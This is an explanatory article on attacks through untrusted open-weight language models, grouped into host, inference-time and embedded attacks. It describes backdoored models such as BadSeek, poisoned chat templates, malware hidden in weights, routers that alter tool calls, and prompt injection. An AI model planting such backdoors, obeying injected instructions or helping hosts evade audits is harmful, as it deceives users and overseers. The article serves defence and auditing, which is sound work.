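# Infrastructure, inference-time and embedded attacks through untrusted open-weight language models

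## What a downloaded language model is made of

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the start of a document or conversation, it computes which fragment of text is likely to come next, adds that fragment, and repeats. Its output depends on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers it learned in training. Some companies keep a model's weights private and sell access to the model, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

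An attacker can reach people who use a downloaded language model through the server that runs it, through the code and files that accompany the weights, or through behaviour trained into the weights. Many people conclude that a downloaded model is safe whoever made it, because they can run it on their own machines, out of sight of the company that made it. Judging these attacks takes some knowledge of what a download contains, what each part does when a request comes in, and how many people have handled the download on the way.

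### One request from start to finish

A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with content and a role: "system" for standing instructions on how the model should act, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model's earlier replies. A model cannot read this list, because all chat models only continue a single sequence of tokens, the small units into which software cuts text, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest public hub for models.

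The chat template is a small program that writes the messages out as one string, with markers to show where each turn begins and who is speaking. Even models built on the same base model can use different markers. Mistral-7B-Instruct uses a pair of instruction tags around each user message, while Zephyr-7B, which has the same base, uses a role label in front of every turn. Hugging Face warns that performance drops drastically with the wrong markers. Many templates also add a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

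Most templates use Jinja2, a general templating language with conditions and loops, so they can do much more than insert markers. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lists tool use, reasoning modes and image handling among the features that depend on them. A template is attractive to an attacker because it runs on every request, before the model reads anything, and because users generally take it for plain formatting.

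Next the tokenizer cuts the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, according to Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*.

The inference engine, which has loaded the weights into memory, then passes the token numbers through the model's layers. Each layer multiplies and combines its input with its own share of the weights. Kimi K3 has 93 layers and 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are used to process any one token. The calculation produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The engine picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until it reaches a token that marks the end of the reply. A common engine for personal machines is llama.cpp, which needs no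 heavy server infrastructure, according to Hugging Face's *llama.cpp*. Other engines include Ollama and vLLM.

Finally, the tokenizer turns the numbers back into text. In a chat program a person reads the text, but in an agent, which is a model connected to tools, another program reads it first. If the text contains a request in a predefined format to run a command or open a web page, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and starts the cycle again. The weights themselves only produce scores for tokens, so a file is opened or a server contacted only when a person or program acts on the text. The harm a bad reply can do therefore depends heavily on the tools connected to the model.

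### What arrives and what the user adds

| Part | What it does | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Determine the score of each possible next token | The download |
| Tokenizer | Converts text to token numbers and back | The download |
| Configuration | Gives the engine settings such as the number of layers | The download |
| Chat template | Turns a conversation into one string | The download, as a rule |
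| Python code | Defines unusual architectures or ways of preparing input | The download, for some models |
| Inference engine | Loads the weights and computes the reply | The user |
| Tools | Let an agent run commands, browse or edit files | The user |
| Data | Prompts, documents and anything else within the tools' reach | The user |

Nearly all of the download is weights. A copy of the coding model *Kimi K2.7 Code* on Hugging Face takes up 595 GB in 87 files. Its chat template is 2.39 kB, about four billionths of the total, but every conversation passes through it.

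Some models come with Python code because model designs have changed, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). Early neural networks consisted of standard layers, and a configuration file could describe them completely. Newer models often have parts that no standard library contains, such as a novel attention mechanism (the component that relates each token to the others). Their developers ship code for those parts so that users don't have to rebuild the architecture by hand. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, a widely used toolkit for loading models, this code runs only if the user switches on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. The loading instructions on the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* have it switched on. Once it is on, the code runs with the same privileges as any other Python program the user starts.

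### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

Three file formats matter for what follows. Pickle is Python's general method of saving objects to disk, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes it as the default for weights in PyTorch, the leading software library for training models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Loading the file runs these instructions, which can call arbitrary code.

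Hugging Face designed safetensors to remove that risk. A safetensors file has a short header, which gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. It has no place for instructions. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an external security audit found some imprecision in the specification but no critical flaw that would let a file run code. Safetensors was the default format on the hub by April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The format protects only the weights file. A model in safetensors format usually comes as a folder that also holds the chat template and any Python code as separate files.

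GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp, packages everything an engine needs, usually in a single file. The specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, lists "single-file deployment" among its aims. A header comes first, then a table of named entries, then the weights. The table holds the settings, the tokenizer's vocabulary and the chat template, which is stored as text. The user usually has to download only one file to run the model, but the template is inside a large binary file that few people would think to open. GGUF files contain no Python code, so the engine must already support the model's architecture.

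### Fine-tuning and quantisation

Downloaded weights are often not the ones the original developer produced. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it needs far less computation than the original training. Developers use it to turn a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into one that answers questions. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune them to add a skill, a language or a tone, or to remove the model's refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but not their number or arrangement, so the new file looks much like the old one from the outside.

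Quantisation means storing weights at lower precision to save memory. At 16 bits each, a common precision for published weights, 2.8 trillion weights would fill 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit weights, which brings the download to 1,453.8 GiB. The Hugging Face user GrEarl published a smaller version, *Kimi K3 GGUF*, which takes up 864.81 GiB at an average of 2.67 bits per weight. Most of it uses a scheme that divides each block of 256 weights into groups of 16 and rounds every weight to one of four levels on a scale chosen for its group. Each block takes up 84 bytes, including the scales.

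In the tensors that GrEarl sampled, rounding this coarse produced a typical error of about 28% of a weight's typical size. An outside user who ran the model found its answers coherent, but nobody had compared its benchmark scores with the original's. The effect on the file's checksum (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) matters more for trust. A quantised file's checksum cannot match any that the developer published, because its numbers differ from the developer's. Users who want to be sure that a quantised file holds the original model and nothing else must repeat the conversion themselves or trust the person who did it.

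The steps can also happen in any order. Hugging Face's *GGUF* explains how to load a quantised file, expand it to full precision, train it further and convert it back, so a file on the hub may be several versions removed from the model it is named after.

### From developer to user

Usually, a developer trains a model and uploads the weights to a public hub. A second party may fine-tune the model. Another party quantises the result, packs it as GGUF and uploads it again, and the user downloads that version. Fogel and colleagues point out that developers typically release full-precision weights and leave it to community members to make the smaller files that people run.

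In April 2026 Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, in about 180,000 model repositories (a repository is the folder in which a hub keeps one model's files). GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the quantised models there. Some developers publish their own GGUF files, so third parties made only some of those counted. The repositories shared just 3,130 distinct chat templates. Most packagers, it seems, copy an existing template, and a user has little reason to expect anything unusual in one. The hub has grown too fast for people to review by hand. Siddiq and colleagues put it at around 2.1 million models in January 2026, and the security researcher Düzgün scanned 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026).

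Anyone who uses GrEarl's version of Kimi K3 relies on at least four parties, not only Moonshot. Moonshot trained the weights and GrEarl requantised them. Instead of a chat template, Moonshot shipped Python code that does the same job, so GrEarl took a template that another user, Xenova, had written to imitate that code, and patched it for llama.cpp. The patched template produced exactly the same text as Moonshot's code in all 28 test cases. Standard llama.cpp could not yet run the model, so users needed a development version from another contributor. GrEarl did not own enough hardware to run the result and relied on an outside user's report that it worked on a rented Amazon machine with eight high-end Nvidia processors. GrEarl documents every step, and nothing here is suspicious.

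Few packages come with evidence of such a history. The GGUF format has fields for the name of the person who quantised the model and for its parent models, but ggml makes them optional, and they contain whatever the packager types. Hugging Face lets uploaders sign their changes cryptographically. A signature shows where a file came from, but Hugging Face states that it does not show the file is safe. Fogel and colleagues observe that people treat a high download count as a sign of safety.

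### Open weights, open source, and where the model runs

Most of these models are not open in the way open-source software is, though people often call them "open source". Open-source software comes with the text its programmers wrote, so others can read it, change it and rebuild the program. The equivalent for a language model would be its training data and training code, and developers usually publish neither in full. A commenter under Schneier's *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025) compared weights to machine code, which a processor runs and people can hardly read. Weights are, if anything, harder to understand, because specialists can translate machine code back into readable instructions but have no equivalent procedure for a trained network. A user can inspect every number in an open-weight model and still not know what the model learned or what data it learned from.

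Licences also differ. Open-source licences allow any use, including commercial use. Moonshot AI gives Kimi K3 away, but a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Very large products that use Kimi K3 must also display its name.

The same weights can be hosted or self-hosted. A hosted model runs on someone else's server. The user sends text over the internet and receives text back, and has to trust the operator about which weights, template and instructions produced it. Moonshot offers Kimi K3 both as a hosted model and as a download, but few people have the hardware to run a model this large themselves. A self-hosted model runs on machines the user controls. Rented machines are a borderline case, because the customer chooses the software but the cloud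 company controls the hardware.

An offline model runs on a machine with no network connection, but self-hosted models are often not offline. The standard commands for llama.cpp download the model from the hub and can start it as a local server. The user may then connect that server to an agent with a browser and a command line. Disconnecting the machine afterwards cuts off the model's network access, but every file in the package is already on the machine.

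## Three places where an attack can sit

In early 2025, critics feared that the website and app of the Chinese startup DeepSeek could pass users' data to the Chinese government. A common answer was to run R1, the company's open-weight reasoning model, on one's own machine. VentureBeat reported that people who had signed up for DeepSeek's chat service had probably already sent their prompts to China, but it saw "no question of data transmission" with R1 itself, because anyone could run it locally. Rich's *DeepSeek Explained*, a guide for users at the University of Notre Dame, compares the model to an engine and the chatbot to the car around it. The guide rejects DeepSeek's own chatbots but lists running the model on one's own hardware as safe. For extra security, it recommends keeping the model on devices with limited internet access, and it advises against building the model into services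 for others.

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (Shankar, 2025) divides the risks of an untrusted model into infrastructure, inference and embedded risks. Shankar argues that untrusted open-weight models can be dangerous, despite what the post describes as a common belief that they pose little risk because people can download them and run them offline. Shankar had just spent a weekend training BadSeek, a coding model with a hidden backdoor.

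### What belongs in each class

An infrastructure attack comes from whoever controls the server or service through which people use the model. In Shankar's example, anyone who chats with a hosted model sends text to a server whose operator can do anything with it. An operator can also change the replies. The main remedy in the post is self-hosting.

An inference-time attack sits in code or files that come with the weights, and it takes effect when someone loads or uses the model. Shankar notes that "model" often means both the weights and the code that runs them, so people who download a model often install both. Malicious code in such a package is much like any other malware, but machine-learning researchers made it fairly common by relying on insecure formats such as pickle. Chat templates, which Shankar's post does not discuss, also belong here because they come with the weights, whether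 or not they contain malware in the usual sense.

An embedded attack is in the weights themselves, as behaviour that the model learned in training or that someone edited in later. Shankar explains that even if the hosting and the code are both trustworthy, an attacker who poisoned the training data or fine-tuned the model can still have made it act differently when certain keywords appear. Shankar considers these attacks the hardest to identify and the least obvious to people who use open models. The Notre Dame guide gives an example of behaviour built into the weights, which it treats as bias. DeepSeek trained its models to refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square, and Rich warns that models derived from them will inherit such biases. Few people would call this refusal an attack, because users can easily see it, but derived models would inherit a hidden behaviour in the same way.

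The same misbehaviour can come from any of these places. For example, a coding assistant might insert a link to an attacker's script into the web pages it writes. A host could cause this by adding a hidden instruction to each conversation, and a commenter under Shankar's post reported trying something similar by changing only the system prompt. Fogel and colleagues put such an instruction in a chat template, and Shankar trained BadSeek to act as though it had received one. Someone who saw only the finished web page could not tell which method the attacker had used.

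### A replacement test

Shankar gives no procedure for sorting cases. The test below is neither from the post nor a standard method in the field. It is a device for this comparison, and it turns the subtraction in the post into steps:

1. Move the same files to a server that the user trusts. If the harm ends, it was an infrastructure attack.
2. If the harm continues, load the same weights with clean code and a clean chat template. If it ends now, it was an inference-time attack.
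3. If the harm survives both changes, the attack is embedded.

Everything else has to stay the same, including the prompts and the engine's settings. The test also needs harm that has already been observed or an attack whose design is known. A backdoored model behaves well at every step unless someone supplies the trigger, so the test can classify attacks but can't find a hidden one.

### Cases that are hard to sort

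A host may advertise one model and run another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could charge for Llama-3.1-405B but serve the 70B version or a heavily quantised copy to save on computing. The host need not tamper with any file. This is an infrastructure attack, because the advertised files would give the answers the customer paid for if they ran on a trusted server. The test therefore has to use the advertised files. If an investigator copied the files that the host actually ran, the trusted server would give the same weaker answers.

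*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three "shadow APIs", resellers that do not document the source of their access and offer well-known models in regions where the official services are closed. Of 24 endpoints, each offering a named model, 11 failed a check based on that model's characteristic output, and another three deviated substantially from the official version. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The paper cautions that such evidence does not establish the operator's intent. An investigator would also have to compare many replies, because a provider can swap the model on only a fraction of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) calls this partial substitution and notes that no single response reveals it.

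A poisoned chat template changes what the model does without changing the weights. Moving a GGUF file to a trusted server does not help, because the template moves with it. Changing the engine does not help much either. When Fogel and colleagues tested poisoned templates in four engines, attack success stayed within 5% of the llama.cpp figure on average. The harm ends when the user restores the original template, which makes this an inference-time attack.

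Attackers can also hide ordinary malware in the weights and leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) altered image classifiers whose weights take up four bytes each. They fixed the first byte, which largely sets a number's sign and size, so that every altered weight stayed small, and filled the other three with pieces of malware. With some retraining, they fitted 36.9 MB of malware into a 178 MB classifier and lost less than 1% of its accuracy. They uploaded some of the altered models to VirusTotal, a scanning service, and none of 58 antivirus engines flagged them. An earlier project, StegoNet, included a gentler method that replaced only the lowest-order bits, which matter least to a number's value.

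Malware stored like this doesn't run by itself. An inference engine treats the altered weights as numbers to multiply, so the attacker needs a separate program to pull the pieces out, reassemble them and run the result.

Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, brought the idea to language models with a method that hides malware in the order of the rows in the model's weight matrices, without changing any weight's value. A matrix with *n* different rows has *n*! possible orderings (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), so the choice of one ordering can record about log₂(*n*!) bits. That is 88 bits for 26 rows and about 43,000 bits, or just over 5 kilobytes, for 4,096 rows. Reordering the neighbouring matrices to match cancels the effect on the model's calculations, apart from small rounding errors. This method also needs a short routine that runs when the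 user loads the model, which could come in a pickle file or in code packaged with the weights.

If the program that extracts the malware from the weights comes with the download, the attack is inference-time, and loading the weights with clean code stops it. In *EvilModel*, that program is already running on the victim's device. The attacker controls part of the device, so this is an infrastructure attack, and moving the files to a trusted machine stops it. Neither attack is embedded, because the weights only store the malware and the harm does not come from what the model computes.

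Some harm involves no attacker. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in the vLLM engine that cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by nearly 30% without any warning. In one example, the model calculated the cost of a food order as $29 on a reference engine and $100 on the faulty one. Developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found a mistake in how the engine handled the model's attention. In about half of the resolved errors that *EKKA* examines, developers compared the engine with another one, which amounts to the second step of the replacement test. This comparison can locate a fault in the code, but it cannot show that anyone intended the fault, as an attack would require.

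Attackers can still exploit an accidental bug. CERT/CC, which publishes warnings about software flaws, describes a memory error in Ollama's quantisation code. An attacker can put the attack in a GGUF file, upload it and start the conversion to read data from the server's memory.

An investigator can also wrongly blame an engine that nobody has tampered with. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, altered only a model's weights, but their backdoor works only when the prompt contains a trigger and the engine uses common speed optimisations. Such optimisations change the order or precision of the arithmetic, which causes tiny numerical differences. The researchers edited the weights to amplify those differences, then trained the model to misbehave when they occurred together with the trigger. Across three kinds of optimisation, average attack success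 ranged from about 62% to 95%. An investigator who swapped the user's fast engine for a plain one would see the harm end and might blame the engine. "Clean code" therefore has to mean a trustworthy copy of the same engine with the same settings. The harm continues with such a copy, which correctly identifies the attack as embedded.

Sleepy Pickle, which the security company Trail of Bits introduced in *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024), combines two classes of attack. An attacker adds instructions to a pickle file that holds clean weights, and when the user loads the file, the instructions alter a small part of the weights in memory. In a demonstration, the company made GPT-2-XL recommend a dangerous fake cure for flu. The stored weights never change, so comparing them with the original reveals nothing. Loading them with clean code ends the harm, so by the test the attack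 is inference-time. But anyone who saved the altered weights from memory and passed them on would be spreading an embedded attack. It seems best to name both classes here, because the attack arrives as code and does its damage through altered weights.

### Microsoft's division into code and weights

In a post about its research on detecting backdoors, Microsoft describes a language model as weights and code and warns that attackers may tamper with either. It treats tampering with the code as a form of malware. An attacker can put malicious code in model files or their metadata so that loading the model runs it, and the first defence is ordinary security practice and malware scanning. Tampering with the weights, which Microsoft calls model poisoning, means training the model to have a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions.

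Microsoft's division largely matches the one between inference-time and embedded attacks, but it has no class for the host. That omission is reasonable for researchers who want to scan model files, but a host can record conversations or substitute a cheaper model without touching any file that a customer could scan. Including the host also helps show what is wrong with the belief about downloaded models, because self-hosting removes the outside operator but does nothing by itself about tampered code or weights.

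Chat templates fit less neatly into the two-way scheme. A poisoned template is code, but it need not run anything that a malware scanner would recognise. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) instead uses timing to separate attacks that run code while a model loads, which safer file formats and scanners address, from behaviour in the weights that appears only while the model is in use. Timing alone would group poisoned templates with poisoned weights, since both act while the model is in use, but their remedies are very different. A user can repair a template by replacing a short piece of text, while repairing poisoned weights requires changing the weights themselves.

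### Delivery routes and prompt injection

Where an attack sits is separate from how it reached the victim. Someone who uploads a model under a name that resembles a trusted company's could have added malicious code, changed the template or altered the weights. "Supply-chain attack" is a common name for this, but it describes only the route.

An attack can also sit in one place and be triggered from another. In another demonstration by Trail of Bits, the attack was code in a pickle file that recorded the text users gave a model. An outsider could then submit a document containing a secret word, and the model's output would include everything the code had recorded.

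In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the server, the code or the weights. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. It suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an attacker can trick into using its powers for the attacker's benefit.

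The replacement test can misclassify prompt injection as an embedded attack. Hidden instructions in a web page work just as well when the model runs on a trusted server with clean code, so the harm survives both replacements. Removing the page ends the harm, but this doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the page could have contained its trigger. The text of the page is a better guide. In prompt injection, the text contains instructions for the harmful act, and a model that nobody has tampered with may well follow them. A backdoor's trigger can be an innocuous phrase that has no special effect on any other model.

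## Infrastructure attacks by whoever runs the model

The user's program encrypts each request to a hosted model, but the operator has to decrypt it before the model can process it. The operator can then store the prompt, pass it on or add hidden instructions. The operator can also edit the reply or generate it with a different model. If the reply goes to an agent, the operator can change a tool call, which is a request in the reply for the agent's software to run a command or edit a file.

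Testing a model's answers cannot reveal all of these acts. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a service can store conversations while still returning correct answers. A changed reply or a substituted model does leave traces in the answers, but the user needs something to compare them with. As a result, evidence on what hosts do with prompts comes mostly from regulators and security researchers, while evidence on altered replies comes mostly from experiments.

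### What happened to DeepSeek users' data

In January 2025, the security company Wiz checked which of DeepSeek's computers anyone could reach over the internet, and within minutes found a database that required no password. One table held more than a million log entries going back to 6 January, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. A visitor could take full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might also have been able to copy files from the server.

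Wiz reported the exposed database to DeepSeek, which promptly secured it. For ethical reasons, the researchers did little more than list what the database contained. Their account shows that outsiders could have read the chats, but not that any outsider besides Wiz did.

South Korea's data protection authority investigated where DeepSeek sent its users' data. According to CADE's *Privacy violations*, the data went to at least three companies in China and one in the United States without clear consent, and DeepSeek's privacy policy at its Korean launch didn't mention the transfers. One recipient was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reported that Volcano Engine received the text of users' prompts. DeepSeek replied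 that Volcano Engine was a separate legal entity from ByteDance, but admitted that it had not fully considered Korean law. It stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine on 10 April 2025.

The authority recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had already transferred. If DeepSeek accepted within ten days, the recommendation would have the force of an official order and the company would have to report what it had done, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). DeepSeek accepted part of the recommendations, published a privacy policy in Korean and resumed downloads on 28 April, about two months after suspending them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. A regulator can stop a transfer, as this case shows, but users cannot check whether every copy of an old prompt is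 gone.

In Germany, the dispute is about storage in China itself. DeepSeek states on its website that the service collects everything users type or upload, along with their location and device details, and keeps it on servers in China. EU law allows a company to send personal data outside the EU only if the EU has recognised the destination country's protection as adequate or the company provides its own safeguards. The EU has not recognised China's protection as adequate. In June 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) concluded that DeepSeek had not shown adequate safeguards, and declared the transfers unlawful. DeepSeek had already ignored a request to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, so the commissioner reported them to Apple and Google as illegal content.

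Both companies refused to block the app, according to *Apple und Google verweigern DeepSeek-Sperre*, a German report from 2026. Their refusal does not settle whether the transfers were lawful. The commissioner now plans to use the formal complaint procedure under the EU's Digital Services Act and, if that fails, go to an independent dispute settlement body. Some lawyers doubt the approach. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* calls it shaky and argues that the chapter of EU law on data transfers does not apply to this case. It also raises concerns about having app stores judge complicated privacy disputes.

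Other governments acted on less evidence. The News' *DeepSeek under 'threat', faces growing scrutiny from government regulators* lists bans on official use in Australia, Taiwan and the Czech Republic, all on security grounds. A ban on government devices is a precaution and doesn't show what happened to anyone's data. Italy blocked the app in January 2025, citing a lack of information about how DeepSeek used personal data. A separate Italian case, about whether DeepSeek warned users that its answers could be false, ended when the company agreed to binding commitments.

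The main suspicion in 2025 was that the Chinese state would read users' prompts. The Berlin commissioner states that Chinese authorities have extensive rights of access to data held by Chinese companies, and that users have no effective legal remedy in China. A careful organisation may well decide to act on the possibility of access alone, but neither the Korean nor the German authority reported that the Chinese state had read users' chats.

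### Prompts forwarded to Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused Moonshot AI of secretly sending customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as the work of its own Kimi model. The accusation implies that data went from China to the United States. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Anthropic traced nearly 300,000 such requests to 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic believes that Moonshot used the answers to train its own models, a practice known as distillation. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek of something similar, with more than 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days in July.

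One Kimi user uploaded Chinese surveillance data and asked whether a certain person was behaving abnormally. The data included video from hundreds of cameras, some of them outside Chinese military facilities. If Anthropic's account is right, the footage went to an American company even though the user had chosen a Chinese service.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but it could see the requests arrive on its own servers. Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond to NDTV Profit's request. China's Commerce Ministry had recently rejected American accusations of industrial-scale distillation as having no factual or legal basis. China's internet regulator still seems to have taken the privacy question seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported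 that the regulator was investigating both companies. As of 22 September, according to Stan, it had questioned staff at both but had not decided on any penalty.

The alleged substitute here was a strong model from a rival, rather than the cheaper, worse model that people usually imagine a host secretly serving. A customer who judged the service by its answers might have been pleased, so good answers are poor evidence that a host is honest. Someone who ran Kimi's published weights on their own server would have avoided this problem.

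### Checking which model a host serves

Many companies host open-weight models that they did not make. Anyone with enough hardware can run the advertised weights and compare the outputs with the host's, which customers of a closed model cannot do.

The comparison is difficult because language models choose their words partly at random, so even two identical copies will rarely give the same long answer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this by using ranks. In a later implementation of the test, the auditor sends a prompt to the host once and runs it 100 times on a trusted local copy. The auditor then scores all the replies with the local model and ranks the host's reply among the others. If the host uses the same model with the same settings, every rank is equally likely. Over many prompts, clustering at certain ranks suggests a different model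 or a heavily quantised copy.

Honest hosts can fail such a test, because they choose their own settings for randomness and repetition or add a default system prompt, and they seldom document any of it. *API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, tries to tolerate these differences. The auditor runs the host's replies through the advertised model and measures how surprising the model finds each token. For a reply with tokens numbered *t*, the score is

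*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²)

where *s*ₜ is the surprise at the token that actually appeared (the negative logarithm of its probability), *H*ₜ is the average surprise the model would expect at that point, and *σ*ₜ² is the variance of that surprise. A reply that the advertised model could easily have written scores near zero. One that contains words the model would hardly have chosen gets a high score.

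An honest host's unusual settings tend to shift the scores of all its replies together. The auditor therefore adjusts the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, until the batch's scores balance around zero. Any replies written by another model should still stand out. The auditor counts the replies that score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest host would plausibly produce. To set that limit, the researchers simulated audits of honest hosts with 16 to 19 different configurations and took the strictest requirement.

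The researchers tested the method on 26 ordinary endpoints from independent hosts, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma-4-31B-it. With 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for every honest endpoint. They then simulated dishonest hosts by replacing 10% of the replies with another model's. The audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in host fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

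The audit can miss a host that swaps in a close relative of the advertised model. In one test, the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version of the advertised model, served from its developer's own platform. The audit essentially never caught it at 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, and caught it only 7% of the time at 25%. When the researchers adapted the rank test to tolerate the same range of honest settings, it never detected 10% substitution with 200 requests. The cheating in these experiments was simulated, so the results don't show how many real hosts cheat.

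*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes how a host that expects an audit can also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. Prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, such as the real conversations and programming questions in *API-TAIL*, are harder for the host to single out. Cost is another obstacle to auditing, since someone who can run a 27-billion-weight model to check a host could often use that model directly instead.

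### Intermediaries between the user and the model

Many developers send their requests through an intermediary, usually called a router or relay, which offers models from many companies through one address. Using one can save money and keep an application running when one provider fails. The shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues audited are relays of this kind.

A router ends the user's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that the whole exchange is therefore in plain text inside the router, including everything that tools send and receive. The user's agent cannot verify that the reply it gets is the one the provider sent. The risk is greater with coding agents, because they run commands and install software on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions. Replacing one package name in a tool call may be enough to install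 malware. The model's safety training cannot prevent this, because the router changes the tool call after the model has written it.

Such tampering has happened in practice. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), a study by Liu and colleagues found malicious routers in the wild that could manipulate tool calls or steal secrets.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, looking for several kinds of misconduct. These models are closed, but a relay for open-weight models has the same opportunity to interfere. Ten of the relays charged less than the official price and ten charged the same or more. The researchers asked questions that the official models answer correctly and cheaper models tend to miss. Seven of the cheaper relays gave noticeably different answers from the official service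 for at least one model, compared with two of the others. With so few relays, a difference this large could still be chance (*p* = 0.07). When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, seven had changed from suspicious to normal or the reverse.

They also looked for added malware in 3,332 replies to harmless requests for code and setup instructions, and confirmed no injected content. Four relays returned tool calls even though the researchers had switched tools off, but none did so in the second round. These tests could still have missed an attack, because the operator of a malicious relay has good reason to leave simple test questions alone and wait for a session that contains passwords or runs commands automatically. The study did not include such sessions.

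For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. The relays may have added long hidden instructions to each request, or they may have inflated the count. The researchers could not tell which. Of the six relays whose account balances they could see, one charged customers for the extra tokens. The relays were not a random sample, and all the requests came from the United States, so these proportions may not hold for the whole market. Users can compare token counts themselves with only a few requests to each service.

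### What protects the user of a hosted model

Contracts and privacy laws give customers grounds for complaint, and the Korean case shows that an authority can change a host's behaviour. But these remedies work slowly, and only against breaches that someone discovers, so a contract that forbids substitution is more useful to a customer who also runs audits. Wu and colleagues note that a difference from the official service may still not be a breach, because the terms may allow the host to fall back on another model.

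Encrypted connections protect text from eavesdroppers on the network, but not from the host or a router, which both have access to the unencrypted text.

A provider can let users detect tampering by signing its replies cryptographically. If a router changes a word, the signature no longer matches. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) argues for this approach because the alternatives, such as scanning replies for anomalies and keeping logs, cannot establish where a reply came from. For example, a forged tool call in the correct format passes a scan. Signatures don't stop the router from reading prompts or protect users from a dishonest provider, which would sign the altered reply. Users can limit some of the damage without the provider's help by having their own software refuse any tool call they have not allowed.

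Confidential computing goes further and aims to hide the text from the machine's owner. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware designed to shut out even the machine's administrator. Before sending anything, the user's program requests attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the software inside. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes this for routers. The router can still forward requests, but its owner should be unable to read or change them.

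Only the sealed part is protected. If the router is sealed but the model's host is not, the host still sees every prompt. Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is harmless, so someone has to inspect it first. The user also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. For a hosted open-weight model, a sealed server could in principle prove that it had loaded the advertised weights, but any backdoor in those weights would still work. The host also has to cooperate, since a customer cannot add a trusted execution environment from outside.

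### When the user becomes the operator

Self-hosting is the strongest defence against the abuses described so far because it removes the outside host. Users who run the model on their own machines know which files the engine loaded, and no other company receives their prompts unless the users' own software sends them. Self-hosting gives less protection on rented machines, where confidential computing is most useful.

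An organisation that moves a model from a host to its own servers takes on the security work the host used to do. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that closed models frequently come with safeguards and monitoring by the provider, whereas open-weight models often arrive as bare files. The companies advise organisations to filter the model's inputs and outputs, restrict who can use it, limit the rate of requests and keep people involved in oversight. An organisation that leaves a host it distrusts but skips these steps may end up running a server that nobody monitors.

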